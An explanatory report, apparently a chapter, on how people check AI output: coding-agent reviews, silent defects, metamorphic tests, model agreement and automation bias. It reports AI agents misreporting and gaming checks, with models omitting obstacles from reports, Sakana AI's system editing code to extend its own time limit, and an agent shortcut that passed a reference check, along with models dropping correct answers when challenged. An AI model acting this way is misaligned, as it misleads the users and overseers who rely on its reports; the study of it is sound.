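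The rule of three doesn't apply here because nobody chooses a program's tests at random from the inputs it will receive. An AI that overlooked the $50 order when writing the program may well overlook it again when writing the tests.

### How developers review an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, which are AI systems that plan a programming task, edit the files and run the code largely by themselves. The developers found the agents' code hard to review because they hadn't written it and there was so much of it. When they asked an agent to fix one problem, they had to reread the rest of the code in case the agent had changed something else. The researchers identified four rules of thumb the developers used to save effort.

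Some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of the work it then did. They had often drafted the plan together with the agent, and reading it took much less time than reading the code. One looked at the plan and the end result and didn't care what happened in between. But the code can depart from a sound plan. Another participant found that the agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about 10% of the time, even though they sounded confident.

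Developers also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One argued that if people made sure the tests covered everything the product needed, nobody would have to look at the code. That would be hard to do, since someone would have to think of every case like the $50 order. Several participants acknowledged that relying on passing tests works only as well as the tests themselves.

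Others relied on a quick look at the code, the agent's explanations or its summary of changes. One looked over the names and inputs of all the functions before submitting code, and another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Such checks can reveal a missing component or an unnecessary function, but are unlikely to reveal that a program uses "more than" where it should use "at least".

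Developers tended to trust the agent when the subject was unfamiliar. One said they usually had to trust it when it used a code library they didn't know, and another felt safer when two agents gave similar answers. A third released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Even when reviewing every line, a person who barely knows the language is mostly judging whether the code looks plausible.

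Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Developers also adjusted their checking to the task. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another let agents work freely on prototypes. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before the current agents were available, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The interviews show which shortcuts experienced users take, but not how many errors those shortcuts let through.

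### Where checks for silent errors break down

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python. Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions, for purposes such as merging class timetables and totalling members' bills. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible defect, which made the built-in tests fail, and a comment pointed it out. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, so the code was wrong but passed the tests.

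Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They had to get the built-in tests to pass before moving on, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions. Even so, participants fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results.

The researchers used the recorded messages, test runs and edits to work out how far each participant got:

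| Stage reached | Tasks | Why some went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the built-in tests alone |
| Some extra checking | 65 | 23 involved only general checks; 2 defects were fixed by other routes |
| A check aimed at the task's requirements | 40 | 5 looked for a different problem |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 participants didn't realise what it showed |
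| Defect recognised | 30 | 4 defects were not successfully fixed |
| Defect fixed | 26 | |

In total, 28 defects were fixed, including two by other routes. Participants did some extra checking in more than nine tasks out of ten, so few of the failures came from not checking at all. Over half of the 43 unfixed defects survived because the checks were too general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its code. The hardest part was working out what to test, since participants recognised a defect 30 of the 35 times they had produced evidence that exposed it.

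Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether the defect remained. In 34 of the 43 tasks where it did (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings were only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

The time participants spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. How thoroughly they thought they had checked was also informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task where they fixed the defect. Finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

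Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

As with other planted errors, the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% (one participant in 12) in the timetable task. The timetable program was supposed to merge classes that overlapped in the same room, but it also merged a class ending at 10:00 with one starting at 10:00. Like the $50 order, this mistake appears only when a test falls exactly on the boundary. Participants' average confidence in the timetable task was still 4.08 out of 5.

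The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done. Participants did extra checking about equally often in both halves, but recognised more of the defects in the second. The feedback may have taught them to check better, but every participant received it, so the improvement may have come from practice instead.

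#### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible failure to make people examine the next piece of code more closely. Overall, participants fixed about two in five silent defects, whether these came before or after a visible one. But the timing seemed to matter, because they fixed 12 of 24 (50%) when the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure and one of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between.

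This suggests that a single success can make people relax again. The researchers call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive because only six participants had a correct task in between. Different tasks also appeared at different points in the sequence, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

Chance may also have made the drop look larger than it was. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure. If their attention had merely returned to that level, they would have fixed about four of the 11, but they fixed only one.

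### Checks that need no known answer

Testing a program requires a way to tell whether each result is right. Software engineers call this a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding one the test oracle problem. The tenant has the same problem with the lease summary. A person can easily see whether a program has sorted five names correctly, but if it adds up 10,000 payments, nobody knows the right total in advance.

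In the billing task in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, a program was supposed to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The faulty version ignored refunds too. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not reveal the fault, because it handled those correctly. But if a member has an approved $40 charge and a $40 refund, the total should be zero, and the faulty program gives $40. A user can run this test without knowing what any real member owes.

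The same idea works on real records. Suppose a program calculates a member's bill as $312.50 and the user doesn't know whether that is right. They add a $40 charge and a $40 refund to the record and run the program again. The total should still be $312.50. If it is $352.50, the program is wrong, even though the user still doesn't know the correct total.

This method is called metamorphic testing. The user changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks whether it does. If f(x) is the program's total for a list of amounts x, and x′ is the same list with a matching charge and refund added, then

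f(x′) = f(x)

If every amount doubles, the total should double as well:

f(2x) = 2 × f(x)

When a program breaks one of these rules, either the program or the rule is wrong. For instance, the rule that doubling the amounts doubles the bill is wrong if the bill includes a fixed membership fee.

Different changes to the input expose different errors. Suppose an AI adds a formula to a spreadsheet of 620 expense claims to calculate the total spent on travel. The table shows which of three possible mistakes each of three metamorphic tests would catch.

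| Test | Expected total | Formula covers only the first 500 rows | Formula ignores refunds | Formula counts meals as travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every amount | Doubles | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Sort the rows in a different order | Stays the same | Almost certainly caught | Missed | Missed |
| Add a $100 train fare and a $100 refund at the bottom | Stays the same | Missed | Caught | Missed |

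Doubling the amounts catches none of these mistakes because each formula doubles its wrong total. If the formula covers only the first 500 rows, sorting will almost certainly change the total because it brings different claims into those rows. None of the tests catches the formula that counts meals as travel, because it applies the wrong rule consistently. A user who thought of that possibility could add a $100 meal and see whether the travel total rose. Users can run metamorphic tests without knowing the right answer, but they still have to think about what could be wrong, and most of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants got stuck at that step.

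Scientists use similar checks on data. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh) describes a computational biology laboratory where researchers test AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, an agent labels whether a fruit fly's leg is on the ground or in the air at each moment. The lead researcher first looks at a graph of the left and right leg positions. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, the researcher can tell that something is wrong without knowing the correct label for any moment.

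But the graph can look right when the labels are wrong. The programming language Python numbers the items in a list from 0, while MATLAB numbers them from 1. If an agent moves data between the two without allowing for this, every label shifts by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the two lines still alternate. The check misses the mistake because it compares the legs with each other, not the labels with the video.

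### Judging the tests themselves

Users can also ask an AI to write the tests. Some researchers have proposed that developers review these tests instead of the code, because the tests are shorter. This works only if developers can tell a good test from a bad one.

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, could judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition the result must meet and raises an error if it doesn't. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion, and judged whether the assertion was right, assuming the function itself was correct. Half of the assertions were wrong, in that they would reject some correct results.

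Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but recognised only 49% of the incorrect ones. If the incorrect assertions are the errors to be found, d′ is about 0.6 and c is about 0.33. Participants could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones to some extent, though much less well than Ben in the earlier example, and they leaned towards accepting. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not they were right.

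One function listed the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is a single 1, but the faulty assertion required two 1s. Of the participants who saw the faulty assertion, 10% recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

If an assertion rejects correct code, a developer who trusts it may change the code until the test passes, and so may an agent told to make every test pass. An assertion that is true but incomplete never rejects a correct result, but it lets some wrong ones through. Even a formal proof, which can cover every possible input, establishes only the property that someone chose to prove.

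Some assertions came with a plain-English comment describing them, but these comments didn't improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. Participants were right 54% of the time when the comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, compared with 63% when there was no comment. The researchers treat that comparison as anecdotal, but the incomplete comments did make participants significantly more confident.

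In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had often tried an example on which it would fail, but usually only to confirm a suspicion. Seven of the 12 judgements that involved intuition were wrong. A programmer who tried a list with a repeated item before forming an opinion would have had a better chance of catching the faulty assertion about shared items.

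The assertions came from the outdated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the study is about how well people recognise bad ones. Knowledge of Python made no measurable difference, unlike in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. This may be because these participants judged the assertions by reading them, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues' participants could run the code on their own inputs.

### Data analysis that answers a different question

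Code can also run without errors and compute the wrong thing. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) give the example of an analyst at an online shop who wants to know how many different products customers bought in November and later returned. The analyst asks an AI how many "items" customers returned, and it gives the number of units, which is 5, although only two different products were returned.

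The code counts units correctly, so a test would not expose a mistake, but "items" can also mean something else. Gu and colleagues argue that misunderstandings like this will persist however good the models become, because ordinary language is ambiguous. A better model might prompt the user to clarify the meaning, but it would first have to detect the ambiguity.

One study, which used an AI that is now outdated, observed 22 professional analysts as they checked analyses the researchers had prepared. The analysts could see the AI's explanation and code, along with tables and charts of the data at each step. They often began by asking what the AI had done, and mainly used the explanation and code to find out. Once they noticed a problem, they turned to the data and asked whether the results made sense.

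This order saves effort, but if an error looks reasonable in the explanation, people may never look at the data. "Count the returned items" sounds fine, but a table of the returned orders would show two rows, one for each product, which would make an answer of 5 look odd. Checking the rows behind one number takes little time, so it makes sense to do it even when the explanation seems right.

In the fruit fly laboratory, an agent made the opposite kind of mistake and got an acceptable number by a bad method. Its task was to compare the flies' speed with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged those results across the group, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed.

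The researchers had a reference answer but missed the error until they reviewed how the agent had reached its result. The error would have mattered little to someone who needed only that number, but someone who used the same code on another group of flies could have got a badly wrong answer. A metamorphic test would probably have exposed the shortcut. Raising the recorded speed of a fly the agent had not used should raise the group average, but the agent's figure would have stayed the same.

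### What an agent leaves out of its report

The more steps an agent takes, the less of its work a user is likely to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Even with better-designed logs, many users will read only the final report, so they depend on it to include anything that went wrong.

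A newer model isn't necessarily better at reporting problems with its work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, these models failed to mention obstacles to their work more often than older models did. The tests don't establish how common such omissions are in everyday use.

An agent may also get around an obstacle in a way the user wouldn't have approved. Passi and Singh recount a case from 2024, when the company Sakana AI was testing a system for automating scientific research. When some experiments ran longer than the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who saw only that an experiment had finished would not know that the limit had changed.

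Checking the entries in an agent's output doesn't reveal work that the agent skipped. Suppose an agent has to enter 200 invoices in a table, can't open 12 of the files, enters the other 188 correctly and reports that the table is ready. A spot check finds no errors, however many rows the user checks. Counting the rows takes seconds and shows that 12 are missing. If the agent had also entered 12 invoices twice, the count would be 200, and the user would have to compare the invoice numbers with the list of files.

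## Asking the model again or asking another model

People can ask an AI to check output that they can't test by running it, such as a lease summary. Suppose a tenant asks whether the lease lets them sublet a room, and the AI answers yes. The tenant could reply "Are you sure?", ask the same question in a new chat, ask a different model, or give a model the lease and the answer and ask it to look for mistakes. Each check takes about a minute, but they test different things.

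### Asking "are you sure?"

Challenging a model in the same chat shows whether it will keep its answer when someone doubts it. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. They then replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate copy of the conversation, with "You are wrong!" Neither reply hinted at the right answer.

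| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": errors corrected | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": errors corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 | 72 | 11 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 14 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 abandoned 54% of its right answers and corrected 9% of its wrong ones. A user who assumed that a changed answer meant the first one was wrong would usually have been mistaken. With Gemini 3 Pro, a change was better evidence of an error, but the model still left 24 of its 31 wrong answers uncorrected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept its answers when asked if it was sure but changed them when told it was wrong, the reverse of GPT-5.2. Users therefore can't tell what a changed or unchanged answer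 indicates unless they know how their model reacts to doubt.

Newer models have replaced all four, and they may change their answers less often when challenged. But the problem had already lasted through several generations. The FlipFlop experiment of 2023, which Saadat and Nemzer build on, found that asking "Are you sure?" often made the models of that time change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

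Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of expressing doubt from the effect of suggesting an answer. The study used small open models, which are much weaker than current commercial ones. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, got 119 of 200 trivia questions right. When Tran asked it to answer again, it corrected none of its 81 errors and abandoned five right answers. When Tran wrote "I think that's wrong", it corrected 12 errors and abandoned 71 right answers. When Tran stated the right answer, it corrected 57 errors, but when Tran stated a plausible wrong one, it abandoned 77 right answers.

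So a model may adopt whatever answer the user suggests. If the tenant asks "Doesn't clause 9 forbid subletting?" and the AI now agrees, the tenant has learned little. It would be more useful to ask for the lease's exact words on subletting, which the tenant can then look up.

### Generating the answer again

Asking again in a new chat removes the influence of the earlier conversation. Language models generate words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes errors that vary between attempts from "stubborn" errors, which recur each time.

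Asking the model again mostly exposes errors that vary between attempts. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of two new attempts will differ from it is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If it gives that answer 98% of the time, the chance is only 4%. Tran's 81 errors were of this persistent kind, and asking again in a new chat corrected none of them.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who asked a model each question 50 times. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Across all cases, its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, so high consistency only slightly raised the chance of a right answer. In a smaller test with ten attempts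 per question, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong on 36% of the questions it answered this consistently.

Both models are out of date, the questions were unusually hard, and Ding notes that a few may have wrong answer keys. Everyday questions would probably produce fewer consistent errors. Consistency was also a better sign of a correct answer for some other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was wrong on 20% of the questions it answered consistently.

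Rewording a question tests more than repeating it. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors that depend on the prompt from those that persist however the user phrases it. When Ding changed the order of the options in 48 of the science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same across all the orders for only 56% of them. Some of its apparent certainty came from the option's position in the list. The tenant can run a similar check, a metamorphic test like those for code, by asking "May I sublet a room?" in one chat and "Does the lease forbid subletting a room?" in another. If the AI answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong.

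Asking the model again can also reveal an omission. If a second summary of the lease mentions the duty to pay for the roof and the first doesn't, the tenant has a reason to look for that clause. If both leave it out, the tenant won't discover the omission by comparing them.

### When two models agree

People often find it reassuring when models agree. Some of the researchers in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study did, and one developer felt safer when two coding agents gave similar answers. But agreement should be less reassuring the more often the models make the same mistakes.

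If two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both are right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. They agree on 82% of questions, and 1/82, or about 1.2%, of the agreed answers are wrong.

If the models tend to fail on the same questions, both probabilities rise. The usual measure of this tendency is the error correlation, φ. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the models are wrong on exactly the same questions. For two equally accurate models,

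P(both wrong) = p² + φp(1 − p)

P(both right) = (1 − p)² + φp(1 − p)

With φ = 0.6, the added term is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.4%. Both models are now wrong 6.4% of the time and right 86.4% of the time. They agree on 92.8% of questions, and 6.9% of the agreed answers (6.4/92.8) are wrong. Agreement reduces the risk of error from 10% to 6.9%, instead of to 1.2%.

The second model's answer can also be treated as a check on the first, with disagreement as the alarm:

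| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 18% | 7.2% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Detection rate (first model's errors that the second disputes) | 90% | 36% |
| False alarm rate (first model's right answers that the second disputes) | 10% | 4% |

If two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If they are equally accurate, the user can't do better than a coin toss without looking at the lease.

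Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose both are wrong on 6.4% of questions, as before, but give the same wrong answer only 60% of the time when this happens. Then 4.3% of their agreed answers are wrong, down from 6.9%. If two models independently give the same seven-digit total for a set of accounts, they are unlikely to have reached it through unrelated mistakes, though both may have made the same mistake, such as counting the same invoice twice.

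### How often models share mistakes

The 60% in that example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

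These models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, judged about 92% of 400 pairs correctly, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. On a second set, about safety, they were right 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small models that anyone can download was only 0.07 on the first set.

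A weaker model can therefore be a more independent checker, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better one. For two models with different error rates p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Based on Hossain and colleagues' averages, if a leading model is wrong 8% of the time, about 5.1% of the answers it shares with a second leading model would be wrong. If the second model were a small one that is wrong 34% of the time, the figure would be about 5.5%, nearly as good. But the small model would disagree with a third of the first model's right answers, compared with fewer than 4% for the second leading model, so the user would have to investigate many more false alarms.

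Asking several models provides less information than asking the same number of independent judges, because the models' errors are correlated. Statisticians estimate how many independent judges a group of n is equivalent to by dividing n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the average error correlation. Hossain and colleagues calculate that ten small-model judges with an average correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and that the three leading models together provide about as much as 1.4. These figures measure how precisely the votes estimate an average, not how often a majority vote is correct.

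Even the average correlation between models' errors may not show how often all the models fail on the same question. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. If the first misses questions 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 4, each pair shares one error and all three fail on question 1. If the third model misses 2 and 3 instead, each pair still shares one error, but the three never all miss the same question. The correlation between each pair's errors is zero in both cases.

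Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 companies all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of open-ended mathematics problems, about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. That was only 17 problems, so the figure is uncertain. But it suggests that nearly every model fails on certain questions, and for those a user gains nothing by asking a fifth or sixth model.

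Models share errors in forecasting too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The models tended to miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so averaging their forecasts would have removed little of the error.

### When people judge with an AI's help

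A person can also give a second opinion if they form their own view of the question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI help affects that view. The researchers chose 3,957 questions on which both people and models make mistakes, such as whether an AI's message is deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which statements about a culture are true. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters. For each question, three people answered alone, three with one form of AI help and three with another. The researchers took each group's most common answer as its verdict.

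In the first form of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, so raters couldn't tell which was the model's top choice. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Share of verdicts that were right | Alone | With Claude's possible answers | With Gemini's smaller questions |
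|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Claude got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | | 21.8% |

Claude's help barely changed the raters' overall accuracy because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On the 65.3% of questions that Claude alone answered correctly, the raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with its help, which added about 4.8 points to their overall accuracy. On the other 34.7%, their accuracy fell by 16.1 points, which subtracted about 5.6. With Gemini's help, accuracy rose by 11.5 points where the model was right, enough to outweigh the loss where it was wrong. With either model's help, people became less likely to correct the model's errors, even though correcting them is the main reason to have a person check.

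These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. The assistants also lacked web search, which the models had when they answered some of the factual questions alone. This may partly explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26.3 points with Claude's possible answers. But with both forms of help, people's accuracy rose on questions the model got right and fell on those it got wrong, which a difference in general ability wouldn't easily produce.

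The help was sometimes valuable. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when the law or medical guidance calls for treating groups differently.

Unaided people also made different mistakes from the models. The unaided groups' errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the models' errors, compared with 0.60 between Claude's and Gemini's. On the questions reserved for testing, someone who always knew which of the two models to believe would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78 or 79%, depending on the model, for someone who always knew whether to believe the people or one of the models.

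Nobody knows in every case whether to prefer the person's answer or the model's, and Shi and colleagues found no reliable substitute for that knowledge. They tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below using only the better of the two sources. An independent human view contains useful information, but the user still has to work out when to prefer it.

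#### Several conflicting answers

Seeing Claude's possible answers rarely helped people notice errors, even though the list showed that more than one answer was defensible. When Claude's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list did worse than if they had chosen at random. They picked the right answer only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred.

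One question was about an assistant that had responded to a user's question about eating disorders as if the user were male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people working alone recognised this claim as deceptive. Claude's list included that answer, but also the argument that the claim was true because the user had never mentioned their gender. Two of the three people who saw the list accepted that argument.

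Conflicting answers have helped in other settings. A participant in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' study found a mistake by comparing two responses, and people in Kim and colleagues' experiment with strange facts accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. In those cases, people could find the problem by comparing statements, but Shi and colleagues' raters had to decide which of several arguments was best, and each gave a plausible reason. So conflicting answers are probably most useful as a prompt to consult the source. If one AI says the tenant may sublet and another says they may not, the tenant should read the clause instead of choosing the better explanation.

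### Asking for criticism

A model asked to criticise an answer can point to a specific possible error instead of only giving a second verdict. If the criticism is that clause 9 of a lease requires the landlord's consent, the tenant can check by reading clause 9, without needing to know how reliable the model is.

AI critics can find many errors, as Litvak's AI reviewers and the *ScientistCrew* auditor did. They can also find some that people miss, such as the misplaced DNA copying in Dong and colleagues' experiment.

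It is less clear how much people add once they have the criticism. Shi and colleagues review earlier work on CriticGPT, a 2024 AI critic for code, which found that it improved individual people's performance but that a person working with it did no better than the model alone. They also report that debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, helps mainly when the debaters know things the judge doesn't. Both findings come from older models. If the critic recognises errors better than the user does, the user may do best to accept most of its objections, but then the final answer depends on the critic being right.

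A critic that finds nothing wrong gives weaker assurance, especially about what an answer leaves out. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) asked four small models whether the answers to worked mathematics problems followed from the solutions. After Madiraju deleted a necessary step, the models still passed 78% to 99% of the solutions. The largest model flagged 29% of solutions containing an invented fact but only 5% of those missing a step.

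Some of those passes were reasonable, because a reader could work out the missing step and the models had to judge only whether the answer followed. Larger models may also do better. Still, a general request to "check this summary" does little to make a model look for a missing clause. The tenant could instead give a model only the lease, ask it to list every clause that could cost them money, and then compare the list with the summary. If the list includes the roof repairs, the tenant will see that the summary left them out and can confirm this by reading one clause.

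## Automation bias

In several of the experiments described so far, people accepted wrong outputs they could have caught. Some read an explanation that contradicted the answer and accepted the answer anyway, and others approved faulty code when one more test would have exposed the fault. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists documented it in aircraft cockpits long before chatbots could summarise documents.

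### Errors in the cockpit

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied how people work with computers that monitor a flight and recommend actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research, distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite that information contradicting it.

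The tenant would make an omission error if the AI summary left out the duty to pay for the roof and the tenant never looked for such a clause in the lease. If the summary wrongly said that the tenant may leave after three years, it would be a commission error to give notice on that basis without reading clause 14.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew a simple simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when the plane passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. For half the students, a computer aid announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map never were.

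The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these events on average, while students without it missed 3%. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time on average.

Over all 100 events, according to Skitka, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 and students without it to 83.7. Skitka and colleagues report that the students without automation outperformed the others, but this is true only of the 12 events where the aid failed. Students with the aid made about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly, about 2.3 fewer when it was silent, and about 3.9 fewer when it gave wrong instructions. If they had kept treating the aid in the same way, it would have done more harm than good once it failed on about one event in five.

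Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system gave a false engine fire warning. The researchers had reminded the pilots that a real fire would show up on five other indicators. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, but in a questionnaire afterwards they said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots tended to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. So people may sincerely but mistakenly say that they checked an output before accepting it.

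### Why people might defer to a machine

Researchers have proposed several explanations for automation bias, and more than one may be correct. People may follow a machine because it saves effort, or because they treat it as an authority that knows more than they do. They may also work less hard when they share a task with it, as they do in groups of people, or feel less responsible for the result. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey emphasised that people with several tasks to do watch the automated one less, especially once it has proved reliable. In a 2012 review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt also pointed to workload and time pressure.

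The simulator experiment gives some support to the shared responsibility explanation. Students who felt that the aid took over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds, and so did those who believed that it made their responses more accurate. The evidence on effort is less clear. Students with the aid reported trying just as hard as students without it and were no better at following the target with the joystick, so any effort they saved on monitoring doesn't seem to have gone into that task.

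Simple trust in the aid doesn't explain the results well either. Students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested effort and learned trust on a larger scale. In the experiment, 2,784 people each looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure that the researchers had chosen themselves but presented as an AI's output, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment in its discussion of automation bias.

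Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one of the AI's, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type corrections rejected fewer figures, as expected under the effort explanation. But they rejected fewer correct figures as well as fewer wrong ones, and 68% of their verdicts were right, compared with 66% in the other group. That difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics.

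To test learned trust, the researchers made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the next seven. Participants either already had firm views about AI or judged each table separately.

About 1,230 participants had completed a survey of their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. Sceptical participants rejected more correct figures, but they caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall. However, four of the seven figures counted in the results were wrong. With an AI that is wrong one time in 50, the same scepticism would produce many more false alarms for each error caught.

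### Experiments with chatbots

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on reasoning problems that have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

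In the first of three experiments, 238 people could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, now an old model, and 121 worked without AI. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some problems and the obvious wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time. Participants consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

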